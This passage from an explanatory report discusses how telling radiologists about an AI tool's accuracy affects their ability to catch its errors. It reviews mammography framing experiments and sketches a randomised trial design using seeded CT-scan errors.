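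Neither approach settles how many errors a reviewer must catch. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could always argue afterwards that its arrangement was the best available. A standard based on seeded errors would need both a minimum for corrections and a limit on spoiled answers. It would also work better for some jobs than others, because testers can know for certain that a scan shows a haemorrhage, but people disagree about what makes a hiring recommendation unfair.

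### A trial that changes only the information

In each of the radiology experiments, everyone received the same information about the AI's accuracy. In the recruiter experiment, the AI's real accuracy changed along with its stated accuracy. To isolate the effect of disclosure, researchers have to keep the AI and its errors the same and change only what they tell reviewers.

Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, trained people with no medical background to find cancers pasted into mammograms. Red boxes marked possible cancers but were sometimes in the wrong place. A mild warning that the boxes could cause people to miss a cancer made no detectable difference compared with a message about their benefits. In a second experiment, one group read that the boxes were accurate and that they should use them, while the other read that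 the boxes were often incorrect and that they should ignore them. The second group missed fewer cancers when a box was in the wrong place and raised fewer false alarms, and it did not miss more cancers when the box was right.

This shows that words alone can change how well people handle an AI's errors. But the strong warning combined information with an instruction, and neither message gave a figure. Every group also received a message, so the difference may have come partly from the praise for the boxes. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) later varied how certain the AI's own message sounded.

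A trial with the CT tool could use 400 past scans with confirmed diagnoses. The tool would be wrong on 16 of the 320 sharp scans and 24 of the 80 blurred ones. Researchers would assign radiologists at random to one of four groups:

| Group | What the radiologists read beforehand |
|---|---|
| 1 | How the tool displays its readings |
| 2 | The same, plus its accuracy on these scans: 90% |
| 3 | The same as group 1, plus its accuracy on sharp scans (95%) and blurred scans (70%) |
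| 4 | The same as group 3, plus an instruction to read blurred scans before looking at the tool's answer |

Each radiologist should belong to only one group, because someone who has seen one group's figure may still remember it when working in another. A fifth group without the tool would show how difficult the scans were. The errors should be ones the tool really made. In an experiment reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, researchers secretly altered 30% of an AI's recommendations. Altering recommendations is a good way to provoke mistakes, but the AI's real test record would no longer be accurate for the cases in the trial.

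If the 90% figure only makes radiologists more willing to accept readings, group 2 will correct fewer errors than group 1 and also change fewer correct readings to wrong ones. If the figures for blur help radiologists tell wrong readings from correct ones, group 3 will correct more of the 24 errors on blurred scans without wrongly changing many more of the 56 correct readings of those scans. The researchers should count the 16 errors on sharp scans separately, because a warning about blur could make radiologists less careful with sharp scans.

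Trials should also record what the radiologist would do for the patient. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainees sometimes categorised a breast image correctly despite a wrong AI estimate. In 19.4% of those cases, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI. A trial that scored only the category would have counted these cases as successful reviews.

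About 20 radiologists per group would probably be enough to detect a rise from 50% to 65% in the share of errors they correct, if individual radiologists' underlying correction rates typically differ from the average by about 15 points. Bernstein and colleagues' study had only five radiologists, but Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 for their radiology experiment.

Errors would still be far more common in the trial than in daily use of a good tool, and this could keep radiologists unusually alert. Kunar and Watson point out that people miss more targets when targets are rare. When they reduced the share of mammograms with cancer from 50% to 10%, their strong warning still reduced false alarms but no longer reduced missed cancers. With a tool that was wrong on 1% of scans, researchers would need 4,000 scans to include 40 errors. A hospital could spread the scans over several months by mixing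 past scans into radiologists' normal lists, as long as someone removed the test reports before they reached a patient's record.
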